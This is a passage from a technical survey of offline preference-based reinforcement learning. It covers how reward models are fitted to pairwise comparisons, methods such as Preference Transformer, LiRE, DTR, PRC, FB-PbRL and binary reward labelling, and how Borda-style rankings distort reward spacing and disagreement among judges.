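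| Reward | Finish in 2 steps | Dawdle for 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 × 1 = 2 | 10 × 0.1 = 1 |
| Original plus 0.5 per step | 2 × 1.5 = 3 | 10 × 0.6 = 6 |

The best policy is to finish under the first reward and to delay finishing under the second. Comparisons between equal-length clips cannot show which reward is right, however many are collected. A negative shift instead favors ending the episode early. If it makes the reward negative at every step, and falling over ends the episode, a walking robot gets the highest return by falling over immediately.

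The shift is harmless if all episodes have the same length, because it then changes every return equally. It is also harmless for a language model that receives a single score at the end of each response. If every token received a reward, a positive shift would favour long responses.

The reward model's design often determines the constant. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024) describes a common design in which the network's final function keeps every reward between −1 and 1. This range is convenient, but the comparisons provide no evidence that zero is in the right place.

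*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes a less troublesome ambiguity in random rewards. If judges compare expected returns, their answers are the same whether a step always earns 1 or earns 0 or 2 with equal probability. This rarely matters, because most reinforcement learning also maximizes expected return.

### Dividing one judgement among many steps

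Suppose a clip shows a robot arm reaching for a lid, fumbling it and then closing the box. A judge who prefers this clip to another doesn't record which moment determined the choice, so the reward model has to divide the credit among the steps.

The loss alone credits every step in a clip equally. If the model gives the preferred clip a probability *P* of winning, the comparison pushes up the predicted reward of every step in that clip with equal weight, 1 − *P*, and pushes down every step in the rejected clip with the same weight. Steps end up with different rewards only because similar steps appear in other comparisons. A fall appears mostly in rejected clips, so its reward drops, while an ordinary stride appears in both kinds, so its reward stays near the middle. A few hundred comparisons may not be enough to separate the steps this way.

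*Search-Based Credit Assignment for Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a plain reward model gave almost the same reward to every step of a clip in a box-closing task. In another task, more than 40% of the true rewards were below 0.05 on a normalised scale, but most of the predictions were around 0.4 to 0.5. Yang and colleagues found that predictions also clustered towards the middle in simulated walking tasks.

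The loss pushes the predicted returns of the two clips apart, but the push fades quickly as the preferred clip's lead grows. Gao and colleagues explain that it stops once the preferred clip has a slightly higher total, although it never quite reaches zero. When the predicted returns differ by 4, the model already gives the preferred clip a 98% chance of winning. Over a 25-step clip, that is an average difference of only 0.16 per step. A model can therefore fit the comparisons very well with rewards that hardly vary.

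Preference Transformer (Kim, Park et al.) replaces the return in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum of step rewards. Kim, Park and colleagues argue that a plain sum of separate step rewards describes human judgements poorly, because people remember striking moments and interpret later events in light of earlier ones. Their network uses a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, to predict each step's reward from the clip up to that point and each step's importance weight from the whole clip.

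With human judgements and IQL, this raised the average normalised score on four AntMaze datasets from 20.2 for a plain reward model to 49.4, where 100 is expert performance. The true task reward gave 58.8. The method also trained a one-legged robot to do double backflips from 300 comparisons. The plain model failed, presumably because the number of turns the robot has already made can't be determined from a single state.

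The importance weights help to fit the comparisons, but Kim, Park and colleagues don't use them in the final reward labels. Later results were less favourable. With 500 comparisons on Meta-World's robot-arm tasks, Choi and colleagues found that Preference Transformer raised success at pulling a lever from 51% to 82% but lowered it at sweeping from 80% to 43%. In Gao and colleagues' experiment with 200 comparisons, it averaged 39% success over the eight tasks, slightly below the plain model's 42%. A flexible network can fit the comparisons and still divide credit wrongly.

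**Search-based credit assignment.** Gao and colleagues bring in outside evidence, a single demonstration of the task by an expert policy. For each step *t* of a judged clip, their program finds the most similar step in the demonstration and measures the distance *d*ₜ between the two. The weight of the step is

$$w_t = \frac{e^{-d_t/\kappa}}{\sum_{j} e^{-d_j/\kappa}}$$

where κ controls how sharply the weights differ. With κ = 0.7, the best setting in their tests, a step that is closer to the demonstration by 0.7 gets about 2.7 times the weight. The reward model then trains on weighted sums in the usual way.

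With 200 comparisons, this raised average success over the eight tasks to 69%. On the box-closing task with 100 comparisons, the combined method succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 18% for imitating the demonstration and 2% for the plain reward model, so the demonstration alone does not explain the gain. With 200 human judgements, the combined method closed the box 56% of the time, compared with 19% for Preference Transformer.

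Someone has to supply the demonstration, though, so the methods being compared don't have equal information. The weighting also gives little weight to a disastrous mistake, because it looks nothing like expert behaviour, even if that mistake was the reason the judge rejected the clip.

**Diffusion-based rewards.** *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) drops the sum over the clip and trains a diffusion model on individual steps. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from data, and it makes smaller errors on data like its training examples. *DPR* converts the error on each step into a score *D* between 0 and 1, with smaller errors giving higher scores. Training raises log *D* for every step of a preferred clip and log(1 − *D*) for every step of a rejected one. The reward label is −log(1 − *D*), averaged over several noise levels, so a score of 0.5 gives a reward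 of 0.69 and a score of 0.9 gives 2.30.

This treats the fumble in a preferred clip as a good step, much as binary reward labelling does. It also does not account for the fact that a preferred clip from a poor pair may be worse than a rejected clip from a good pair. A second version, C-DPR, is meant to make the division less sharp. It runs the network twice for each step, once with a "preferred" flag and once with a "rejected" flag, and compares the two errors.

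The table gives average scores on nine locomotion datasets with judgements from crowd workers. TD3BC is an offline algorithm that adds a penalty for departing from recorded actions.

| Offline algorithm | Plain reward model | DPR | C-DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 52.4 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| IQL | 72.7 | 78.8 | 79.3 |
| TD3BC | 45.9 | 79.5 | 81.1 |

The gain is small with IQL and large with the other two, so the value of a better reward model depends heavily on the algorithm that uses it. On tasks with a simulated hand, only IQL benefited. Pang and colleagues say it is unclear why diffusion models do better than the Bradley-Terry approach. On the locomotion tasks, DPR with IQL reached 64.8 after training on only two comparisons. Two comparisons can contain very little information about how to walk, so a good score on these datasets is weak evidence that the reward model is accurate.

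Breaking up the pairs can also reduce the damage from judges' mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the force 1 − *P* is greatest when the model gives the recorded outcome a low probability, so a mislabelled pair can have more influence than a correct one. In *Similarity as Reward Alignment*, Rajaram, Cotton and Sinz (2025) instead summarise all the preferred clips in a single vector and reward behaviour that resembles it. Their results were stable when they flipped up to 20% of the labels, while some alternatives lost as much as 73% of their performance on particular datasets. With 40% of the labels flipped, every method deteriorated.

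### Recovering the strength of a preference

A single comparison doesn't record whether the winner was slightly better or far better. Asking judges to rate the difference takes more effort, so Choi and colleagues infer it from ordinary comparisons. Their method, LiRE, arranges clips in a ranked list.

To place a new clip, the judge first compares it with the clip in the middle of the list. If the new clip is better, the next comparison is with the middle of the upper half, and so on. Four comparisons are enough to place a clip in a list of 15. If the judge calls two clips equal, they share a rank. The program then trains the reward model on every pair in the list. This assumes that preferences are consistent, so that if C beats B and B beats A, C also beats A.

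These extra pairs carry information about strength of preference. To fit all three results, the model has to score B between A and C, which makes the gap between A and C larger than the gap between B and either of them. When each clip appears in only one pair, the comparisons don't show where it stands relative to clips outside that pair. A ranking is still an indirect measure of strength, because it records how many clips lie between two others, not how much better the judge thought one was. If most of the recorded clips are mediocre, the ranking will exaggerate the differences among them.

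In LiRE's main experiments, each list used 100 comparisons. Each comparison produced an average of about 11 training pairs, but the judge saw only about 0.47 new clips per comparison, rather than the two they would see if every pair were separate. LiRE therefore gets more information about each clip but covers fewer clips with the same number of comparisons.

LiRE also changes the formula for the judge's choice from the Bradley-Terry model to

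$$P(\tau_1 \succ \tau_2)=\frac{\hat R(\tau_1)}{\hat R(\tau_1)+\hat R(\tau_2)}$$

with all rewards positive. This has the same effect as replacing each Bradley-Terry return with its exponential, so returns of 0, 1 and 2 become 1, 2.7 and 7.4. Good clips end up further apart. Under this formula, adding a constant does change the predictions, while multiplying every reward by a constant doesn't. The zero point is no longer arbitrary within the model, but it comes from the new assumption about judges and not from any new evidence.

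Choi and colleagues tested the two changes separately, using 500 comparisons from a program with access to the true reward. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Method | Press button | Close box | Pull lever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, Bradley-Terry | 9.6 | 10.3 | 50.5 |
| Ranked lists, Bradley-Terry | 12.9 | 22.7 | 57.9 |
| Separate pairs, new formula | 36.9 | 11.3 | 70.2 |
| Ranked lists, new formula | 67.2 | 51.5 | 95.7 |

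Both changes matter, and on the first two tasks their combined gain is much larger than the sum of their separate gains. With 200 human comparisons on a new button-pressing dataset, the ranked lists raised success from 38% to 78% under the Bradley-Terry model, and the new formula raised it further to 91%. One of the researchers made all of those judgements, so the test provides little information about disagreement between judges.

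LiRE's main practical limit is that each question depends on the previous answer, so it needs a judge who is available while the lists are being built, and it can't be applied in full to an existing file of unrelated pairs. Ranking also takes longer than separate comparisons would if many judges could make them in parallel.

### Errors that ordinary pessimism misses

CQL and IQL guard against actions that are missing from the data, but not against a wrong reward label on a recorded action. *In-Dataset Trajectory Return Regularization for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Tu, Sun and colleagues) illustrates the problem with a six-state environment. The dataset contains four two-step trajectories: *s*₁→*s*₃→*s*₅, *s*₁→*s*₄→*s*₆, *s*₂→*s*₄→*s*₅ and *s*₂→*s*₄→*s*₆.

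| Step | True reward | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|
| *s*₁→*s*₃ | 2 | 2 |
| *s*₃→*s*₅ | 2 | 2 |
| *s*₁→*s*₄ | 1 | 1.5 |
| *s*₂→*s*₄ | 2.5 | 2 |
| *s*₄→*s*₅ | 2 | 3 |
| *s*₄→*s*₆ | 1 | 1.5 |

From *s*₁, the best path is through *s*₃, with a true return of 4. An algorithm that combines parts of different trajectories can also take *s*₁→*s*₄→*s*₅, although no recorded trajectory follows that whole path. The algorithm chooses this path because its fitted return is 4.5, but its true return is only 3. A penalty on unrecorded actions does not apply here, because every step on the path appears in the data.

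The fitted rewards also give the right winner in all four of the example's comparisons between whole trajectories. These comparisons don't reveal the overestimate at *s*₄→*s*₅ because an underestimate at *s*₂→*s*₄ partly cancels it in the one recorded trajectory that contains both steps. A reward model can therefore be accurate on recorded comparisons and still be unsafe to optimise, even offline.

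Tu and colleagues limit this recombination with DTR, a method that builds on the Decision Transformer, a network that learns to imitate recorded actions given the return that followed them. Given a high return as input at *s*₁, such a network copies the recorded trajectory through *s*₃. DTR begins mostly with this imitation and gradually gives more weight to actions with high *Q*-values. It also fits several reward models, puts their outputs on a common scale and averages them, which makes good and bad steps easier to tell apart without magnifying any one model's errors.

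On nine locomotion datasets with crowd workers' judgements, DTR averaged 82.9, compared with 77.4 for the best earlier method, 73.3 for a plain reward model with IQL, and 67.5 for the Decision Transformer alone. So combining trajectories improves the average score despite the errors it causes. Keeping the weight on *Q*-values constant lowered DTR's score to 79.6, and removing the reward scaling lowered it to 80.3.

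In *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning on Explicitly Constrained Policies*, Xu, Suresh and colleagues (2025) place a hard limit on the policy's actions. Their method, PRC, first trains a network to imitate the recorded behaviour, then restricts the policy to actions within a fixed distance of the network's action in each state. A large enough error in the reward model can outweigh a KL penalty, but PRC's policy stays within its limit however high the predicted reward is outside it.

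After fitting the reward model to recorded comparisons, PRC runs the policy in the simulator and scores the new behaviour with that model, so it isn't strictly offline. In an earlier version of the work, *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024), the predicted and true returns of PRC's policies rose and fell together during training. With a KL penalty or no penalty, the predicted return sometimes rose while the true return fell.

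PRC averaged 74.4 over nine locomotion datasets, compared with 58.9 for a KL penalty, 65.3 for the same reward model with IQL and 81.2 for IQL with true rewards. The preference methods' scores are all optimistic because each is the best score during training, which a user couldn't identify without the true reward, and because the reward model learned from a million comparisons generated by a program. The size of the limit also needs tuning, since a very tight limit only reproduces the recorded behaviour.

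### Learning about the environment first

In all these methods, the reward model learns which features of a state matter from a limited number of comparisons. Yang and colleagues' method, FB-PbRL, instead learns much of this from unlabelled trajectories, which are usually far more plentiful. Before using any preferences, it learns how actions lead to future states.

It represents each state *s*′ by a vector *B*(*s*′), and each state, action and task by a vector *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*). Here *z* is a vector of perhaps a few hundred numbers that describes a task. Training makes the inner product *F*(*s*, *a*, *z*)·*B*(*s*′) approximate how often the agent will visit *s*′ after taking action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less. If the reward is a linear function of *B*, the expected return is simply

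$$Q(s,a)=F(s,a,z)\cdot z$$

The method can therefore obtain a policy for a new task by finding the right *z*. To find *z* from preferences, it averages *B* over each clip to get vectors *b*⁺ for the preferred clip and *b*⁻ for the rejected one, and minimises −log σ(*z*·*b*⁺ − *z*·*b*⁻). With *B* fixed and suitably scaled, this is the Bradley-Terry loss for a linear reward, and any local minimum is also a global one. FB-PbRL then fine-tunes *F* and *B* along with *z*, because the initial vectors may not separate good and bad behaviour on the task.

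Yang and colleagues describe this method as learning without a reward model, but it still assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model. The main change is that the features come from unlabelled data. They tested the method on trajectories from agents that had explored without a task, using 2,000 comparisons generated by a program. The table gives average returns over four tasks for each simulated robot. The middle column shows results for a method that uses the same pre-training but fits an ordinary reward model to the preferences.

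| Robot | Best earlier preference method | Pre-training plus reward model | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 | 714 | 847 |

For the Cheetah and Walker, most of the improvement over earlier methods appeared even with an ordinary reward model, so it came mainly from pre-training. The preference loss on *z* improved performance further for all three robots. In a related test on the Quadruped, cutting the comparisons from 2,000 to 200 lowered performance by only about 10%.

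FB-PbRL's advantage was less consistent when the preferences came from people. On a Meta-World button-pressing task, it succeeded 71% of the time and LiRE 70%. On two tasks in which a simulated hand turns a pen, it scored 89 on one dataset, where the best alternative scored 75, and 70 on the other, where the best alternative scored 76. The second dataset had little recorded behaviour for pre-training. FB-PbRL is also still limited by how well the data covers the task. When a simulated point had to reach a corner that the exploring agents had rarely visited, it earned an average return of 6, compared with 78 for the best earlier method.

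## Can each side of a comparison simply be labelled good or bad?

Most of the methods in the previous section fit a reward model and then use it to label the record. Binary reward labelling, which Xu and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses no reward model. It labels every step of a preferred clip +1 and every step of a rejected clip −1, then trains an offline algorithm such as IQL or CQL on those labels.

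Xu and colleagues prove that in a common case, no other labels fit the recorded comparisons better than marking the preferred clip good and the other bad. These labels can still look crude, since even a preferred clip can contain mistakes.

### The best labels for a record

Suppose the record has *N* pairs of clips, with *T* steps in each clip. Write *r*⁺ for a label in the preferred clip of a pair and *r*⁻ for a label in the rejected clip. Xu and colleagues define the best labels as those that minimise

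$$G=\sum_{i=1}^{N}F(\Delta_i),\qquad \Delta_i=\sum_{t=1}^{T}r^{+}_{i,t}-\sum_{t=1}^{T}r^{-}_{i,t}$$

Here Δᵢ is the preferred clip's return minus the other clip's return, and *F* measures how badly the labels predict the judge's choice. *F* can be any function that decreases as Δ grows, such as the Bradley-Terry loss, *F*(Δ) = log(1 + e^−Δ). Every label must lie between −1 and 1, and the same action in the same state must always have the same label.

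The rule about repeats makes no difference if every state-action pair in the record is unique. Xu and colleagues argue that this is usual. A robot's states and actions are continuous quantities, so exact repeats are unlikely, and a language-model dataset often has just two answers to each prompt. (If every token counts as a step, though, two answers that open with the same words do share steps.)

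Without repeats, the proof takes two derivatives:

$$\frac{\partial G}{\partial r^{+}_{i,t}}=F'(\Delta_i)<0,\qquad \frac{\partial G}{\partial r^{-}_{i,t}}=-F'(\Delta_i)>0$$

Raising any label in a preferred clip lowers the loss, and so does lowering any label in a rejected clip, whatever the other labels are. The loss is therefore lowest when every step in a preferred clip is labelled +1 and every step in a rejected clip is labelled −1. The proof doesn't use the exact shape of *F*, so Xu and colleagues don't need the exact Bradley-Terry curve.

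If the labels had no bounds, there would be no best ones, because doubling every label would always reduce the loss further. The bounds also determine whether the bad label is 0 or −1. Xu and colleagues give the range as 0 to 1 when they define the problem and as −1 to 1 in the proof, but the same argument works for both. As with the dawdling robot, comparisons between equal-length clips can't show which range is right, though the choice between them can change the best policy.

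"Best" here means the best fit to the recorded choices, including the judge's mistakes. With 20-step clips, binary labels give the preferred clip a return of 20 and the rejected clip a return of −20. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if returns differ by 40, the judge would almost never choose the clip with the lower return. If the true returns differ by 1, the judge would choose that clip 27% of the time. The lemma therefore doesn't show that binary labels are close to the true rewards.

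### Fitting a reward function to the labels

Some offline algorithms learn a model of the environment, including its rewards, before they train a policy. With binary labels, they fit the reward function to +1 and −1. Theorem 4.5 in Xu and colleagues' paper compares this approach with fitting a reward model directly to the comparisons.

The theorem assumes that the algorithm minimises absolute error and that its predictions stay between −1 and 1. The error for one pair is then

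$$\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau^{+}}\left|1-\hat r(s,a)\right|+\sum_{(s,a)\in\tau^{-}}\left|\hat r(s,a)+1\right| = 2T-\left(\hat R(\tau^{+})-\hat R(\tau^{-})\right)$$

Fitting the labels also increases the preferred clip's predicted reward relative to the other clip's. If no steps repeat and the reward function is flexible enough, both methods have the same solution, which is to predict +1 and −1. If *F* is a straight line, the two methods solve the same optimisation problem even when steps repeat.

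The Bradley-Terry loss isn't a straight line. For this case, Xu and colleagues prove that the gradients from any single pair point in the same direction under both methods, and they prove matching results for value functions. But the lengths of the gradients differ. With binary labels and absolute error, every pair has a weight of 1. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the weight is 1 − *P*, where *P* is the probability that the model already gives to the recorded outcome:

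| Preferred clip's predicted lead | Bradley-Terry weight | Binary-label weight |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 1 |

Training adds up the gradients from many pairs, so each pair's weight affects the overall direction. Suppose one pair would raise a parameter of the network and another would lower it by the same amount. With binary labels, the two gradients cancel out. If the model gives the preferred clips leads of 2 and −2, the Bradley-Terry loss multiplies the gradients by 0.12 and 0.88, and the parameter falls. The two methods may therefore learn different rewards from a whole dataset even if they agree on each pair separately.

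The error measure also matters when the same step has conflicting labels. Suppose a step occurs in three preferred clips and one rejected clip. Squared error is smallest at the average of the labels, (1 + 1 + 1 − 1)/4 = 0.5, whereas absolute error is smallest at the majority label, +1. Xu and colleagues describe the effective label as the average, which is correct for IQL and CQL because both fit their *Q*-values by squared error, but not for the absolute error in their own theorem. They acknowledge that averaged labels are no longer optimal when steps repeat.

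Something like averaging presumably happens even without exact repeats. The training data will often contain two very similar steps, one labelled +1 and the other −1, and a neural network that can't fit both will predict a value in between. This is probably helpful, since a network that memorised every label would also memorise the judge's mistakes. The lemma doesn't account for this smoothing.

### Results on simulated robots

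Xu and colleagues tested the method on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour for offline reinforcement learning. They used three simulated robots, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d, with three datasets for each. The "medium" data come from a partly trained policy, the "medium-replay" data from everything such a policy did during training, and the "medium-expert" data from a mixture of medium and expert policies.

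Pairs of 20-step clips were drawn at random, and the true rewards were rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. A program generated each judgement by a random draw from the Bradley-Terry model, so no human took part and the judgements followed the assumed model exactly.

The baselines were a plain reward model and inverse preference learning (IPL), which adapts IQL to learn a value function from comparisons without a separate reward model. IPL also had access to the full D4RL dataset without rewards, which gave it more information than binary labelling had. On D4RL's scale, 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. The scores are for the policy at the end of training, which avoids inflating them by picking the best checkpoint afterwards.

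| Dataset | True rewards | Binary labels | Reward model | IPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 98.05 | 75.93 | 56.52 | 39.71 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 62.61 | 61.72 | 57.36 | 21.14 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 87.12 | 92.17 | 87.52 | 34.91 |
| Hopper medium | 57.16 | 36.39 | 43.38 | 51.15 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 94.07 | 28.50 | 24.44 | 7.48 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 97.71 | 97.57 | 74.91 | 28.44 |
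| Walker2d medium | 80.77 | 49.70 | 58.55 | 67.33 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 75.44 | 34.94 | 13.26 | 14.87 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 111.74 | 109.94 | 90.10 | 85.76 |
| Total | 764.67 | 586.86 | 506.04 | 350.79 |

Training with binary labels achieved 77% of the total score obtained with true rewards, compared with 66% for the reward model. Binary labels beat the reward model on seven of the nine datasets, but four of these account for the whole difference in the totals: HalfCheetah medium, Hopper medium-expert, Walker2d medium-replay and Walker2d medium-expert. On the other five datasets combined, the reward model was ahead by about 3 points. Some results also varied a lot, such as the reward model's score of 90.1 ± 35.0 on Walker2d medium-expert.

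On Hopper medium and Walker2d medium, binary labels did worst of the three preference methods and IPL did best. IPL's additional data may have helped it, but the plain reward model had no additional data and still beat binary labels by 7 and 9 points.

Binary labels came closest to true rewards on the medium-expert data, and scored higher than them on HalfCheetah. This is probably because these datasets contain two very different levels of skill. If expert steps earned 0.2 more than medium steps, two 20-step clips would differ in return by 4, and the judge would prefer the expert clip 98% of the time. If two clips from the same medium policy differed by only 0.02 per step, the judge would prefer the better one just 60% of the time, so many labels would be wrong. Such errors would also explain why binary labels scored lower than true rewards on the medium data for Hopper and Walker2d, but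 not why they scored much higher on HalfCheetah medium.

Xu and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. As the number decreased, performance fell more slowly with binary labels than with the reward model. With enough comparisons, binary labels did as well as true rewards. This is weak evidence for the labels, since DPR did well on such datasets with only two comparisons.

### When clips appear in several comparisons

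When clips appear in more than one comparison, the reward model should do better than binary labels, because binary labels are no longer optimal and the reward model directly approximates the optimal labels. To test this, Xu and colleagues chose some clips from a pool and compared each with several others. In one setting, 80% of the pairs contained a clip that also appeared in other pairs, and binary labels still produced better policies than the reward model.

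In another test, the program judged every pair ten times, as might happen if several people looked at the same clips. Binary labels matched or outperformed the reward model on the two datasets tested. If seven of the ten judgements favour the first clip, its steps have an average label of 0.4 and the other clip's steps have an average of −0.4. A close contest therefore gives average labels closer to zero than a unanimous one.

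To explain the results with repeated clips, Xu and colleagues measured the gap between the average label on preferred clips and the average label on rejected clips. The gap was 1.58 to 1.93 for binary labels and 0.31 to 0.42 for the reward model. They took the larger gap as a sign that binary labels preserve more of the information in the preferences.

But the gap is a poor measure of information. If the judge tossed a coin for every pair, binary labels without repeats would still have a gap of exactly 2, while an accurate reward model would show none. Multiplying the reward model's predictions by five would also widen its gap without adding information about the clips. The reward model's gap was already large. An average difference of 0.4 per step adds up to 8 over 20 steps, which corresponds to a 99.97% chance of winning. A better test would compare both sets of labels with the true rewards,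 which are available in a simulation.

### What a label means on average

A single binary label depends on which opponent a clip happened to meet and on the judge's luck. Its average over many possible comparisons has a precise meaning. Suppose the opponent τ′ is a random draw from the dataset, and let *W*(τ) be the chance that clip τ wins. The label is +1 with probability *W*(τ) and −1 otherwise, so

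$$\mathbb{E}[\text{label}]=W(\tau)-\left(1-W(\tau)\right)=2W(\tau)-1,\qquad W(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{\tau'}\left[P(\tau\succ\tau')\right]$$

The expected label is twice the chance of beating a random opponent, minus one. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) call this chance the Borda score, after Jean-Charles de Borda's eighteenth-century voting rule.

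Under the Bradley-Terry model, a clip with a higher return has a better chance against every opponent, so it also has a higher expected label. Suppose that the clips in a dataset have returns of 0, 2 or 6:

| Return | Share of the dataset | Chance of winning | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 41% | −0.18 |
| 2 | 10% | 76% | 0.51 |
| 6 | 10% | 95% | 0.89 |

For a return of 2, for instance, the chance is 0.8 × 0.881 + 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.018 = 0.756, so a clip with that return is labelled −1 in about a quarter of its comparisons. Individual labels are therefore often misleading, but on average they put the clips in the right order.

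A Bradley-Terry reward model would put them in the same order. Halpern and colleagues prove this for an idealised case with unlimited comparisons and a separate score *r*(*y*) for each response *y*. At the minimum of the loss, the derivative with respect to each score is zero, which means that

$$W(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\sigma\left(r(y)-r(z)\right)\right]$$

The right-hand side rises with *r*(*y*), so the response with the higher chance of winning must also have the higher score, even if the judges don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they do follow it, the fitted scores also have the right spacing, up to the usual constant, whereas expected binary labels don't.

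### When the spacing matters

Suppose an agent can choose between a safe action that always returns 2 and a gamble that returns 6 or 0 with equal probability. The gamble has the higher mean return, 3. But its mean label is (0.89 − 0.18)/2 = 0.36, compared with 0.51 for the safe action. An agent trained on the expected labels would choose the safe action and lose a third of the achievable return.

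A clip with a return of 2 already beats most clips in the dataset, so a higher return raises its expected label less. Raising the return from 0 to 2 adds 0.69 to the expected label, but raising it from 2 to 6 adds only 0.38, although the increase in return is twice as large. Expected labels therefore preserve the order of returns for single trajectories, but not always for averages over several possible trajectories.

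The result also depends on the other clips in the dataset, even when the task stays the same. If 10% of the clips had a return of 0, 10% had a return of 2 and 80% had a return of 6, the expected labels would be −0.87, −0.70 and 0.20. The gamble would average −0.34 and correctly beat the safe action, at −0.70.

This problem can occur even without randomness. An agent's episode may contain many clips, and the offline algorithm adds up their labels. In the original dataset, a clip with a return of 6 followed by one with a return of 0 is better than two clips with returns of 2 each, because the total return is 6 rather than 4. But the second sequence has the higher expected label, averaging 0.51 per step compared with 0.36 for the first.

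In the framework of *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, data are sufficient for a task when any two reward functions that would produce the same data also lead to an acceptable policy. The order of trajectories is not sufficient for choosing between a gamble and a certain return. Returns of 0, 2 and 6 have the same order as returns of 0, 2 and 3, but an even gamble between the lowest and highest returns is better than a certain 2 only in the first case. Noisy comparisons also contain information about the spacing of returns, because 6 beats 2 about 98% of the time and 3 beats 2 only 73% of the time. A correctly specified Bradley-Terry model can use this difference to recover the spacing. With binary labels, how often a trajectory is labelled good depends on both the spacing and the trajectories it was compared with.

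For a language model, the spacing between rewards matters because of the KL penalty, even though adding tokens involves no randomness. With a penalty of strength 1, the ideal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by e^reward, then rescales the results to add up to one. With the true returns, this raises the probability of a response worth 6, relative to one worth 2, by a factor of about 55. With the expected binary labels, the factor is about 1.5. A weaker penalty would increase that factor, but it would multiply every gap by the same amount, so the gap between 2 and 6 would still be about half the gap between 0 and 2, when it should be twice as large.

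### When judges want different things

So far we have assumed that all judges agree about the returns. If they disagree, even single responses can be ranked in a different order from their average values. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from wealthy families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students, but a few depend on that information.

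Suppose that including the information makes an answer 1 point worse for 80% of users and 10 points better for the other 20%. The information adds 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 points on average, so it should stay. But an answer with the information loses 80% of comparisons with one that omits it. If wins are labelled +1 and losses −1, its expected label is −0.6, because each comparison counts equally however much the user cares.

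A Bradley-Terry reward model produces the same error because it ranks by the same chance of winning. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that least-squares regression would recover the average value if users could report their values as numbers. Binary labelling also uses regression, but it fits wins and losses rather than reported values.

Halpern and colleagues point out that ranking responses by their chance of winning favours broadly acceptable ones over those that some people love and others hate. This may be desirable in a compromise, but it can also reward blandness. The ranking is also sensitive to near-copies. If a language model generates the same answer in twenty slightly different wordings, beating that answer counts twenty times.

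*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Yang, 2025) studies how much average utility comparison-based training can lose. It assumes that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model, with a parameter β for how strongly choices depend on utility. In the worst case, the best achievable average utility is about β times what standard reinforcement learning from human feedback or DPO achieves, even without a KL penalty. With the penalty, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with β or even have no limit, depending on how the pairs are sampled. Nash learning from human feedback, which optimises a policy directly against pairwise preferences without first reducing them to a score, does better. Its worst-case ratio is about β/2 with or without a KL limit, and Yang shows that no method can guarantee a lower one.

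### Classifiers as reward models

A reward model that scores new responses can also be trained on binary labels. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) splits each comparison into two separate examples, a winner and a loser, and trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response is a winner without seeing the other response in the pair. If the classifier gives a response a probability *p* of winning, the response's reward is the logit, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

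The argument for this method is that a reward model doesn't always need to predict the judge's probabilities. If its only job is to choose the best of several responses, it just has to rank them correctly. Sun and colleagues call this order consistency:

$$\left(\hat r(x_1,y_1)-\hat r(x_2,y_2)\right)\left(r(x_1,y_1)-r(x_2,y_2)\right)>0$$

for any two different prompt-response pairs. A classifier that labels the winner good and the loser bad has ranked them correctly. It can therefore get the order wrong only if it misclassifies at least one of them, so the rate of wrong orders is at most the sum of the two error rates. If it misses 10% of winners and 15% of losers, it misorders at most 25% of pairs.

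This bound concerns the recorded order, which may differ from the true order. Sun and colleagues also prove a bound for the true order, but it needs very clean data. For example, suppose the model agrees with 99.5% of judgements, and for 95% of pairs the judge is right at least 97.3% of the time. With one choice of parameters, the bound then guarantees only that the model orders at least 65% of pairs correctly. A model can't predict a judge's random mistakes, so 99.5% agreement is possible only if the judge is almost never wrong. The theorem therefore can't explain why a classifier would be good at handling noisy judgements.

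With enough data, the classifier's *p* equals *W*, the chance of beating a random opponent. Taking the logit of *p* undoes part of the compression in the binary labels. In the original example, returns of 0, 2 and 6 have logits of −0.36, 1.13 and 2.87, so the even gamble now averages 1.26 and correctly beats the safe action's 1.13.

The correction is incomplete, though. If we vary the gamble's chance of returning 6 instead of 0, the true returns make it worth taking whenever that chance exceeds 33%. An agent using the logits would take it only above 46%, and one using the expected binary labels only above 64%. Sun and colleagues prove that the logit is never below the true Bradley-Terry reward minus a constant, but this lower bound doesn't ensure that the logits are spaced like the true rewards.

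### Classifiers against Bradley-Terry models

*Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025), the conference version of the same work, compared the two kinds of reward model in more than 12,000 runs. The responses came from three open language models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, each with and without additional fine-tuning. The prompts came from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets.

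An existing reward model served as the true reward, and a program added mistakes, more often when two responses had similar scores. The new reward models were small networks or, for classification only, collections of decision trees, and took a numerical summary of each text as input. Sun and colleagues tested each reward model by using it to choose the best of 500 responses to each test prompt, then measuring the true reward of the chosen responses.

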